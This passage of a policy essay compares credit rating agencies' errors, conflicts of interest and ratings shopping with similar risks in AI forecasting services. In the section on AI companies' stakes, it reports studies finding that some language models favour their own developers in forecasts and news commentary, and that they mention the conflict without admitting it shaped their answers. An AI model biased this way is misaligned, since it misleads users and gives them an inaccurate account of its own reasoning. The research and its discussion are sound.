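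The SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, reported that in January 2007 a Moody's analyst in New York looked into why an investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's model, and found a coding error in Moody's model. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven issuers, whose notes had a face value of just under $1 billion. Moody's fixed the code on 12 February but left the ratings unchanged. One member of the rating committee wrote that he would rather minimise the effect on the ratings than "allow for the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug".

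On 27 April the committee voted against a downgrade. It considered the damage to Moody's reputation, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and its wish not to vindicate a competitor that had criticised them. Moody's rules barred the committee from considering any of these. When it began to cut the ratings in January 2008, it cited market conditions and did not mention the error. The Financial Times exposed the error in May 2008, and Moody's discussed it publicly in July, about 18 months after discovering it. Moody's then dismissed three senior managers. The SEC decided not to bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether American law applied to a decision made in France and Britain about notes sold in Europe.

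In this case, one faulty program had affected eleven ratings. The error came to light because the bank had built its own model separately. If the bank had used Moody's code, the two results would have matched and the analyst would have had no reason to look for an error.

S&P made a different kind of mistake in August 2011. Hours before S&P downgraded the United States, the Treasury received an advance copy of the agency's report and found that it overestimated future debt by about $2 trillion. Congress had just passed a law that limited annual spending, and official forecasters had measured the savings against a baseline in which that spending grew with inflation, at about 2.5% a year. S&P subtracted those savings from a higher baseline, in which spending grew with the economy, at about 5% a year. John Bellows of the Treasury explained the mismatch in a post that Independent Australia republished.

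S&P switched to the lower baseline and went ahead with the downgrade that evening. The next day Standard & Poor's (2011) stated that the change had not affected its decision, because it mainly looks three to five years ahead and the change had lowered its debt estimate for 2015 by only $272 billion, from 81% to 79% of GDP. Its estimate for 2021 had fallen from 93% to 85%.

S&P made a mathematical error by measuring savings from one baseline and subtracting them from another. *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (Economics One, 2011), by the economist John Taylor, defended S&P against this charge and called the dispute a difference of opinion about the future, since the Congressional Budget Office itself publishes a scenario with faster spending growth. Taylor is right that faster growth was a reasonable forecast, but S&P still needed to use the same baseline for both steps. A writer for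 the Tax Policy Center found the error easy to understand but "remarkably sloppy", and disputed S&P's view that it did not matter, because eight points of GDP is a large change in the path of the debt.

The two sides can both be right about whether the error mattered. A rating based mainly on the next few years and on distrust of Congress could stay the same after the correction. But readers of the report could not check this, because they could not tell how much weight S&P gave to the ten-year debt figures. S&P still handled its error far better than Moody's had, because it changed the figure within hours and acknowledged the change within a day.

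### Why a clean record can mislead

Customers often judge a forecaster by its record, which works poorly for rare events. Suppose an agency says that bonds with its top grade default less than 1% of the time, and none has defaulted so far. If the true rate were 1% and defaults were independent, the chance that *n* bonds would all survive would be 0.99^*n*, which is about 0.049 for 300 bonds. So it takes about 300 independent bonds without a default to rule out a 1% default rate at the usual 5% level.

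Testing safer grades takes much longer records. Ruling out a default rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 bonds with no defaults. Showing that Aaa bonds meet Moody's benchmark would take about 187,000, if investors lost the full value of the bond in each default. That is more than four times the number of mortgage slices that Moody's rated Aaa from 2000 to 2007.

All these figures assume that outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that 300 bonds depend on one housing market. They all repay unless there is a national slump, which has a 10% chance and would make them all default. The agency then has a 90% chance of a perfect record on the 300 bonds, although each had a 10% chance of default, so that record is no more evidence about its ratings than the outcome of a single bond.

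Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two defaults, *n* loans give roughly as much information about the default rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. In the mild slump above, *ρ* is about 0.019, so 300 loans give as much information as about 45 independent ones. In the severe slump, *ρ* is about 0.17, so they give as much as about six.

S&P's published record on mortgage-backed securities still looked excellent two months after the mass downgrades began. Up to 15 September 2007, only 0.04% of the securities it had first rated AAA had defaulted, and 1.09% of those it had first rated BBB, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The record was accurate, but most of it came from years of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could usually sell the house or refinance.

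AI forecasters can give the same false comfort. The earlier example of 500 loans showed that customers could quickly expose a provider that forecasts a 1% default rate when the true rate is 3%, but it assumed that defaults were independent. Suppose instead that the rate is 1% in normal quarters and 21% in the one quarter in ten when credit is scarce, which still averages 3%. In a normal quarter about five loans default, as the provider forecast, so its record looks accurate until the quarter in which about 105 default.

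### Do AI forecasters share their errors?

Most AI forecasters run on the same few frontier models, so a weakness in one model can affect every product built on it. Switching to another developer's model helps only if that model makes different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on questions with three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The link with accuracy matters more for forecasting because customers want the most accurate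 models.

Two models in the study, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between them. A bank that bought forecasts built on each model would think it had two independent opinions, even though both forecasts could share the same errors.

Exam questions are not forecasts. People also fall for well-designed wrong answers, so comparing models with random choice makes their shared errors look more unusual than they are. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested forecasting more directly by giving six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search tools. The correlation between the models' squared errors across questions was 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events from mid-2025 onwards, which came mostly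 after the models' training data ended.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will both score badly if it happens, even if neither made a mistake. The 0.62 correlation therefore reflects both unlikely outcomes and shared errors, and the study does not separate them.

The men's football World Cup in 2026 offered a cleaner test, because nobody could know the results in advance. In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models from six companies to predict all 104 matches before kickoff. Each model could search the web and received the same briefing on the teams. On average, the models predicted 63.9% of outcomes correctly, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favourite. They agreed with one another on 76.0% of the matches, more often than they were right. A majority vote of the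 models was right 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) separately tested four AI agents on the same tournament. The agents made the same pick in 92% of matches, and the correlation between their probabilities and the market's was between 0.97 and 0.99.

Asking five more models added very little to the answer from one. These results do not show that the models forecast badly, because football depends heavily on chance and backing the favourite is usually sensible. Each of the six models predicted between 8 and 14 draws when 27 occurred, but a draw is seldom the most likely result of a match, so even a good forecaster would predict too few. The shared briefing probably also increased the models' agreement.

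The market price is a likely reason that many forecasts share errors. No entrant on ForecastBench reliably beat the price it had been given, and Dominus also found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with that price. One entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. This does not prove copying, since half the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where most forecasters would agree anyway. But if many AI forecasters start from the same price, an error in that price will affect all of them.

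The problem would get worse if AI systems also did much of the trading that sets the price. Forecasters would then be relying on a price that earlier forecasts had produced, much as the agencies based CDO ratings on their own grades for mortgage slices. This risk is hypothetical for now, and human traders with their own information would reduce it.

Alur and colleagues estimated a small leak of answers into their own test data. Such leaks can raise the scores of many systems at once, because the systems learn from and search much the same web pages. Li and colleagues looked for the effect of results memorised in training and found little on average. The Claude models' scores before and after the training cutoff differed by at most about 0.03. But on prominent events, which a sales presentation would probably feature, the models did relatively well when they could have memorised the result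 and relatively badly when they could not.

AI forecasters are at least as exposed to shared errors as the agencies were, because they rely on so few models and the best models tend to make the same mistakes. But they have a better chance than the agencies of discovering these errors, because a record that covers elections, weather, court cases and sport contains many separate tests. A provider that forecasts only loan defaults lacks this advantage, since one recession could make most of its forecasts wrong.

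### A deadline for correcting errors

When an AI forecast provider learns of a material error in its system, it should have to tell every affected client and issue corrected forecasts by fixed deadlines. Five working days for the warning and 30 days for the corrections would be reasonable, because S&P acknowledged its baseline error within a day and an AI forecaster can rerun its questions without waiting for a committee.

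The duty should cover faults in code, data or method that change forecasts by more than the normal variation between runs. It should not cover forecasts that merely turned out badly, or it would apply whenever an event given a 10% chance happened. The deadline should run from the day an employee or customer reports the fault, even if managers haven't yet agreed that it matters. At Moody's, the argument about whether a fault mattered lasted for months.

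The Moody's committee worried about investors who had relied on the old ratings, and a sudden correction can hurt them. But keeping quiet about an error protects existing holders and harms anyone who buys while the rating is still too high. A more serious drawback is that providers may avoid looking for faults if finding one means they must disclose it by a deadline. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring regular checks, but they can't remove it.

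The case for a deadline is strong when the problem is a coding error or a wrong input, which somebody discovers on a particular day. It is weaker for assumptions such as a 4% annual rise in house prices, which look worse only gradually. For these, a provider should publish the main assumptions along with the forecast and show how the forecast changes if they are wrong. Moody's was able to do this. In March 2007 it calculated that if a tenth of the securities in an all-subprime CDO defaulted at once and the rest fell by four notches, every bond in the CDO would be downgraded and all those below AAA would become junk. Investors would have found that calculation far more useful before they bought the bonds.

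## Conflicts of interest: who pays the forecaster and who trades on the forecast

Moody's had a commercial reason not to show buyers that calculation. The banks that arranged the CDOs paid for the ratings, and a warning that a few defaults could turn most of the bonds into junk would have made the CDOs harder to sell.

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to judge for the benefit of others stands to gain from a particular answer. The conflict comes from the person's position, so it can exist even when the judgement is right. An error is a wrong judgement, whatever caused it. Fraud is deliberate deception, in which someone states what he does not believe. In the CPDO case, the faulty code was an error, and the committee had a conflict when it weighed Moody's reputation against a downgrade.

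Conflicts of interest are hard to detect from results alone. If fees distort ratings, the errors should benefit whoever pays, but a bad assumption can produce the same pattern, as when one about house prices made thousands of mortgage ratings too high at once. The most convincing tests therefore compare similar ratings that differ in who paid or in how much the agency stood to gain.

### How borrowers came to pay

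For six decades investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share one manual instead of each buying their own. After the railway Penn Central defaulted on more than $80 million of short-term debt in June 1970, other borrowers became willing to pay for proof that they were safer. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings from agencies it recognised to set brokers' capital requirements, which made a good rating even more valuable to borrowers.

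### What the fees did to the ratings

Moody's and S&P began charging issuers four years apart, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its rating of each bond served as the benchmark. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised larger fees, where S&P had most to gain from a generous rating, or bonds with weaker credit, where the issuer had most to gain from a better one.

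This is good evidence that the payer affects the grade, because a recession or a change in bond quality would have affected both agencies. It does not show that the new ratings were less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) came closer to measuring accuracy by comparing the AAA share that one leading agency's model allowed for 916 CDOs with the share the agency approved. The agency often approved more, and the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model received the largest increases. CDOs with larger increases later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. After accounting for both the increased shares and the looser default standard, the paper found that the average AAA slice had the protection of a BBB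 one.

An analyst can have good reasons to depart from a model, and Moody's adjustments to its subprime model had made ratings stricter. The adjustments in this study are harder to defend, because they left investors worse off and the known features of the deals did little to explain them. The study has no direct evidence of motives, so its results cannot show whether the adjustments came from a wish to please the arranger or from honest overconfidence.

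Regulators had often hoped that competition would discipline the agencies. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* by studying Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival. In industries where Fitch gained more business, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found that this link vanished after they controlled for lasting differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflated company ratings is mixed.

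The evidence on mortgage securities also includes the agencies' emails. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) summarised the findings of the Senate subcommittee he chaired. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex securities. In one email, an S&P analyst complained that the agency could have released a new ratings model months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans (which fall between prime and subprime) "to preserve market share". In July 2006, S&P adopted a model that required 40% more protection for BBB subprime securities, but did not apply it to securities it had already rated.

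Rating agencies could give a deal their top rating despite an analyst's doubts, as they did with a CDO called Vertical. UBS asked S&P and Moody's to rate it in early 2007, and the UBS banker did not cooperate with the analysts. An S&P analyst wrote "Deals likely not to perform". Both agencies still rated the top four slices AAA in April, then downgraded the CDO six months later.

The subcommittee chose emails that supported its case, and one of them was incomplete. In it, a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to a higher fee on the understanding that Moody's would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The day before the hearing, the subcommittee learned of a longer version in which Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of the fee. The emails prove that clients applied pressure and that some staff felt it, but statistical studies are needed to estimate how many ratings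 changed as a result.

### The defence of the agencies

Agencies have always answered that their reputation is worth more than any single fee. They argue that a rating is useless to the borrower if investors don't trust it, so an agency that sold favorable ratings would soon lose its business. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this on company ratings. If agencies protected their clients, bond prices should have reflected more of a downgrade before it was announced when the agency had a stronger reason to delay it. They found no such pattern and concluded that reputation outweighed the conflict.

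The same firms' mortgage ratings failed a few years later. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) offers an explanation based on a mathematical model. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When those products become a major source of income, an agency with a good reputation eventually profits by inflating ratings, even though this damages its reputation. This fits the record. Thousands of companies paid for corporate ratings, and no single company mattered much to an agency's profits, while a handful of banks supplied most of the fast-growing mortgage business. Those who made the decisions also expected to have left their jobs before the results came in. According to Levin, one banker answered an analyst's questions with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

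Investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. A fund that already holds a bond does not want it downgraded. A fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds benefits when a bond with a high yield gets a generous rating, because the fund can then buy it and earn the extra return. Egan-Jones, an agency that became known for ratings paid for by investors, later took fees from issuers too. In 2022 the SEC penalised it for letting its founder help decide a client's rating while he was involved in winning that client's business, and for rating a client that supplied at least a tenth of its revenue.

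Even so, Egan-Jones's earlier work is some of the best evidence that it matters who pays. Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones began rating a company for investors, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in its credit risk. Becker and Milbourn had found the reverse for Fitch, which, like S&P, charged issuers. Competition seems to help when the rival is paid by a different kind of customer.

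### Shopping among honest forecasters

Ratings can be too favourable even if every agency is honest, because the seller can choose the agency whose error helps it most. Suppose three agencies assess the same bond, their opinions are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. If the seller asks all three and publishes only the most favourable opinion, that opinion will on average be too favourable by 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations. With ten agencies, the figure rises to about 1.54.

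Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that the problem grows with complicated securities because honest agencies disagree more about them, so the best opinion is further above the average. Buyers could correct for this if they knew how many opinions the seller had asked for, but sellers seldom told them. Requiring two published ratings helps, because the average of the best two out of three is only 0.42 standard deviations too high.

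Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) concluded that ratings shopping was only part of the problem with CDOs, because agencies also loosened their own standards to match a more generous rival. They found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, whereas shopping alone would predict that they defaulted less often. A seller's threat to go elsewhere can therefore inflate ratings as much as actually doing so.

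AI forecasters make it cheap to shop for a favorable forecast. Alur and colleagues found that single runs are unstable, so a seller can rerun the same provider's forecaster and choose the result it prefers. The run that Astral Codex Ten bought cost only $8.

Suppose a company wants to publish its risk of default, so it asks a forecaster the same question several times and publishes the lowest answer. The forecaster's typical answer is 5%, and about two runs in three give an answer between 3% and 8%. (That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, where the noise is roughly symmetrical.)

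| Runs | Average bias, in standard deviations | Typical published risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% | $8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.3% | $24 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4% | $80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5% | $800 |

For $80 the company has halved its apparent risk without anyone making a false statement. The size of the noise is an assumption, and a provider can reduce the noise by averaging. If each answer is the average of ten runs, as in systems that combine several agents, the noise shrinks by a factor of the square root of ten. The lowest of ten such answers would be about 4%, and getting them would cost the company more.

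Averaging does not stop a client from trying different wordings of a question, and an AI forecaster will answer as many as the client can think of. "Will the company default by 2028?" and "Will the company miss a payment by 2028?" may look alike in a brochure and give quite different numbers. A client can also take the question to several providers. Their systems rest on similar models and share many errors, so the client gains less from shopping around than the table suggests, but every answer still contains those errors.

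### Who has a stake in an AI forecast

The closest parallel to a bond issuer is a client who commissions a forecast to publish it. An investor who buys a forecast for private use wants it to be right, so the conflict arises when the customer and the reader are different people. There is no public case yet of a company shopping for a favorable AI forecast, which is unsurprising in such a small market.

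Providers may also trade on their own forecasts. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the founder who turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi did so before his company, Preseen, existed, so he had no customers to mislead. Agarwal, whose firm led Preseen's first funding round, reports that it now has pilots with hedge funds and with a financial data and media company. A provider that can profit from trading has a reason to keep its best forecasts for itself, or to trade before its clients receive them. Clients' interests can also conflict, since two hedge funds that want to buy the same mispriced contract each want the forecast first.

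FutureSearch has so far published simulated trades. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a test on 153 Kalshi markets in February 2026, in which the program would have bought 24 positions but placed no real orders. Its *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports on a simulated stock portfolio that by May 2026 had returned 21% a year more than its market risk would explain. These results reveal no trading conflict, but one could arise in a thin market, where publishing a forecast could move the price by itself. On whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets in February, for example, the forecast was 45% and the market price 6%, but so few people were offering to sell that the simulated fund could spend only $60.

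The provider's incentive to publish a false forecast depends heavily on how long it holds its position. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill passes and costs 30 cents, and the provider privately puts the chance at 35%. If it buys the contract and waits for the vote, it expects to make 5 cents, and publishing a false number adds nothing because its profit depends only on the vote. If it instead publishes a forecast of 60% and readers push the price up to 50 cents, it can sell at once for a profit of 20 cents, even though it doesn't believe its own forecast.

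AI companies have a third kind of stake, because their models answer questions about AI companies and the laws that govern them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Which company they named should not affect the answer. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a rival such as OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

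Some models may have read the question as asking about the named company's prospects, which would make the difference reasonable. The researchers therefore ran a second test that asked whether any company would reach human-level AI through language models, with the company's name appearing only as a tag on a quoted post. The newest Claude Opus models still favoured Anthropic. Their answers in the first test often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the number. The biases were often small, and the team had developed most of the tests on Claude, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies.

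*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for the same tendency in how models discuss bad news. It gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative stories about those companies and asked about each story in 25 ways. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were significantly more lenient towards their own makers than towards the other companies (p < 0.00001), while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google were not. On a scale where 1 means total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15. The two studies disagree about OpenAI, probably because commenting on a news story leaves more room for a favourable tone than choosing a probability.

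No one has yet run such a test on forecasts of AI policy, where much more money is at stake. Two AI forecasters put the probability of a treaty to slow AI development at 1% and 2.2%. Those estimates could be fair, but the companies whose models such systems run on would lose business if the treaty passed. Finke and Casper point out that a bias toward the developer's interests could come from a deliberate choice by the developer, an unintended effect of training, or goals the model developed without anyone choosing them. Whether the bias is fraud or error depends on the developer's intent, but the user gets the same skewed forecast in every case.

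AI forecasters are easier to test for bias than rating committees. A customer can ask a model the same question with one company's name and then with another's, but nobody could ask a committee to judge the same bond twice with the issuer's name changed. Such a test can also show whether a remedy works. When Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade answers labelled with the names of different models, the labels affected the agents' choices. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favoured candidates or products that matched the identity they believed they had in 20 of 24 tests, so hiding names may help more widely, though it can't help when the question is about AI regulation itself.

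### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a firm that sells investment commentary, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by its founder, James van Geelen, and Alap Shah, an investment manager. They stated at the start that it was a scenario and not a prediction. It looks back from June 2028 on a slump in which AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. It names real companies whose business would suffer, including payment networks and the delivery service DoorDash.

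The next day, a Monday, shares in several of the companies the authors had named fell sharply, with DoorDash and American Express down more than 5%. Shah said his fund had short positions in such companies, meaning it had sold borrowed shares and would profit if their prices fell.

The scenario cannot explain all of the day's losses. President Trump had raised his planned global tariff over the weekend, and IBM fell about 13% after Anthropic described how its AI could modernise old business software. But investors and news reports at the time linked the falls in payment and delivery shares to the scenario, and no other news about those companies explains the falls equally well.

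Shah had a conflict of interest, because he stood to gain if readers took the scenario seriously. That does not make the scenario wrong or dishonest. Someone who sincerely expects AI to damage payment companies would naturally bet against them, and a fund without a position would have less reason to do the research. Short sellers have exposed real frauds at companies they bet against. No one can call the scenario an error or test its calibration, because it described one possible future and gave no probability.

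The seriousness of the conflict would depend on whether readers knew of the position before they traded and whether the fund closed it during the fall. A fund with a $10 million short position in shares that drop 6% in a day can take a $600,000 profit that evening, even if nothing in the scenario happens. If it keeps the position until 2028, it makes money only if the shares are still lower then. Ordinary disclosure rules would not settle either question, because the quarterly reports that large American investment managers file list only long positions and can arrive 45 days after the quarter ends, according to 13Foresight, a site that compiles them.

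People wrote this scenario, but an AI forecaster can produce similar ones in minutes and attach a probability to each. The probability would make the claim easier to check later, and probably more persuasive on the Monday morning.

### Remedies for shopping

The SEC's Rule 17g-5 was meant to make rating shopping harder by giving rival agencies the same information. Since 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured security has had to post the data it gives that agency on a protected website, where other recognised agencies can use it to publish their own ratings. Agencies have published few of these unsolicited ratings, since analysing a mortgage deal takes days of skilled work and nobody pays them for it. The rule also bars an agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and keeps analysts out of fee negotiations.

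Disclosure suits AI forecasts better than it suited credit ratings, because anyone given the same question and documents could run a rival forecaster for a few dollars. A client that publishes a forecast it commissioned should therefore also publish the exact question and the documents it gave the system. The provider should disclose how many times the client ran the question or a close variant, along with the median answer. Together these disclosures would expose most attempts to shop for a favorable forecast within one provider. A determined client could still open accounts under other names, or use several providers and disclose only one, so the rule would work best if clients also had to list every forecast they had bought on the subject.

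A more ambitious idea would take the choice of forecaster away from the party that pays. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to do this for structured securities. A board with a majority of investors, overseen by the SEC, would have assigned an agency to give each security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought further ratings afterwards. House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with an order for the SEC to conduct a study and then set up the system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never created the board.

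Critics of the board argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would assume the government had approved an assigned rating. Both problems are real, and the second would have added to the unthinking trust that made bad ratings so harmful. Still, the plan addressed the conflict more directly than anything Congress enacted. It proved hard to adopt and was never tried, so whether it would have worked is unknown.

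Two recent papers propose similar reforms for AI evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes a detailed scheme for outside bodies that would check AI systems under a state licence. AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluator for each job and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. A company could not pick its own evaluator, but it could object to one because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators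 could veto.

The proposal answers one objection to the Franken plan by making future assignments depend on reviews of each evaluator's past work. Its precedents support it less than they seem to. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that inspects auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Drug companies' fees help pay for reviews by a government agency, which has no competitors. The closest match among the models Kalkar and colleagues list is in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint an outside expert to examine a firm at the firm's expense.

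A pooled fund makes sense for checking the records of AI forecast providers, because one assignment could cover thousands of forecasts. Assigning a provider to each question would cost far more than the $8 forecast itself. The case for the fund is moderately strong in principle, but no direct evidence supports it yet.

### Remedies for trading

Disclosure is the usual first step when a forecaster has money at stake. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against Capital Gains Research Bureau, an advisory firm that bought shares, recommended them to its subscribers as long-term investments and sold them within days, after the price rose. The court held that an investment adviser had to disclose this practice even if its advice was honest. European Union rules go further in one respect by requiring anyone whose net short position reaches 0.5% of a company's shares to publish it.

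Telling readers about a conflict does not reliably protect them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to disclose this incentive and about $24 when they did, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Users are in much the same position when a model mentions its conflict of interest but still gives them a skewed number.

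A trading blackout targets the incentive directly. Starting in 2002, American rules barred stock analysts at brokerage firms from trading a company's securities from 30 days before they published a report on it until five days after. An AI forecaster that updates every hour would always be in a blackout, so the same rule would effectively ban its provider from trading. Some providers would stop publishing and trade privately, and the public would lose their forecasts.

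A narrower blackout would work better. A provider should not trade on a new forecast until every client entitled to it has had it for a day. If it holds a position in the subject of a published forecast, it should not reduce that position for 30 days or until the question resolves, whichever comes first. The second rule would have let a fund like Shah's publish while short, provided it kept the position after the shares fell. Some honest traders would lose money because they could not exit when the facts changed. The rule could allow an early exit if the provider first published a revised forecast and waited a day, so that readers would learn of the change before it traded.

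## Mechanical reliance: rules and contracts that use a forecast without judging it

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only people who are free to discount the forecast. A bank whose capital requirement depends on a credit rating has to use the rating, even if it knows who paid for it and thinks the rating is too high.

Mechanical reliance means acting on a rating or forecast because a rule or contract requires it, without making one's own judgement. Suppose an AI forecaster puts a company's risk of default at 6%, and three banks then refuse it a loan. The first has studied the company's accounts and concluded that 6% is about right. This is informed reliance, because the bank weighed the forecast with other evidence. The second has a policy of refusing every loan with a forecast risk above 5%, which is mechanical reliance. The third has neither a policy nor an opinion and refuses because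 its competitors did, which is imitation. Better accounts could change the first bank's mind, but the second will lend only if the forecast falls, and the third only if its competitors lend.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, makes a similar distinction. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) let firms use the ratings of credit rating agencies (CRAs) as one input, but firms remain responsible for their own assessment of the borrower.

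### How ratings entered the law

In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises America's national banks, barred banks from buying "speculative" securities. He relied on "recognized rating manuals" to define that word, which meant those of Moody's, Poor's, Standard and Fitch. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, insurance and pension regulators adopted similar rules over the following decades.

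The SEC's 1975 capital rules for brokers also used ratings, but the SEC worried that the word "recognized" was too vague. A bogus firm might sell AAA ratings to anyone, and a broker could claim that those ratings counted. The SEC therefore designated Moody's, S&P and Fitch as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It admitted only four more firms in the next 25 years, and mergers had cut the total back to three by the end of 2000. Other regulators borrowed the SEC's list. By 1997 more than 1,000 securities regulations referred to the recognized agencies, as did another 1,200 in banking, real estate and pensions, according to Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*.

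Ratings also came to determine how much capital banks needed. Before the crisis, an American bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better. The international Basel II agreement of 2004 used ratings in the same way. For every $100 million of securitised loans, a bank using the agreement's standard approach needed $1.6 million of capital if the rating was AA- or better, $8 million if BBB and $28 million if BB.

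### Information or a licence

Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls these privileges "regulatory licenses" and argues that they would make a good rating worth buying even if it gave investors no new information. Thomas McGuire of Moody's similarly said in a 1995 speech, cited by Mollengarden, that once governments regulate with ratings, issuers pay for "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government".

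*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, 2010) examines Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian agency that was already rating American companies when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Recognition gave investors no new information about those companies, but it made the DBRS ratings count under the rules. Afterwards, bond yields moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. When DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond.

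Kisgen and Strahan found that DBRS's generous ratings drove the effect of recognition on yields, and that the effect was larger near the investment-grade cutoff, where many rules apply. If recognition had worked mainly by convincing investors that DBRS was a good judge of credit, its harsher ratings should have raised yields about as much as its generous ones lowered them. The findings are strong evidence that investors pay for the regulatory licence itself, apart from the information in the rating.

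Companies with lower ratings do default more often, so Partnoy goes too far when he argues that ratings have little or no informational value. He replies that anyone who follows market prices and the news could produce ratings that match defaults. He may be right, but a small investor still saves time by looking up a rating instead of working one out.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered every federal agency to find the references to credit ratings in its regulations, remove them and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. The FSB's principles, published three months later, asked regulators to do this "wherever possible", but Congress allowed no such exception. Mollengarden compared the rules of several agencies before and after:

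| What the rule governs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits that foreign banks may count towards their required US reserves | Investment-grade rating | Issuer has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
| Foreign banks that may hold futures customers' money | Over $1 billion of capital, or one of the top two ratings | Over $1 billion of capital |
| Credit unions' checks on brokers | Consider recognised agencies' reports, among other sources | Consider "external assessments of creditworthiness", among other sources |
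| Short-term debt that foreign banks may pledge | One of the top two short-term ratings | Same rule still in force in 2017 |

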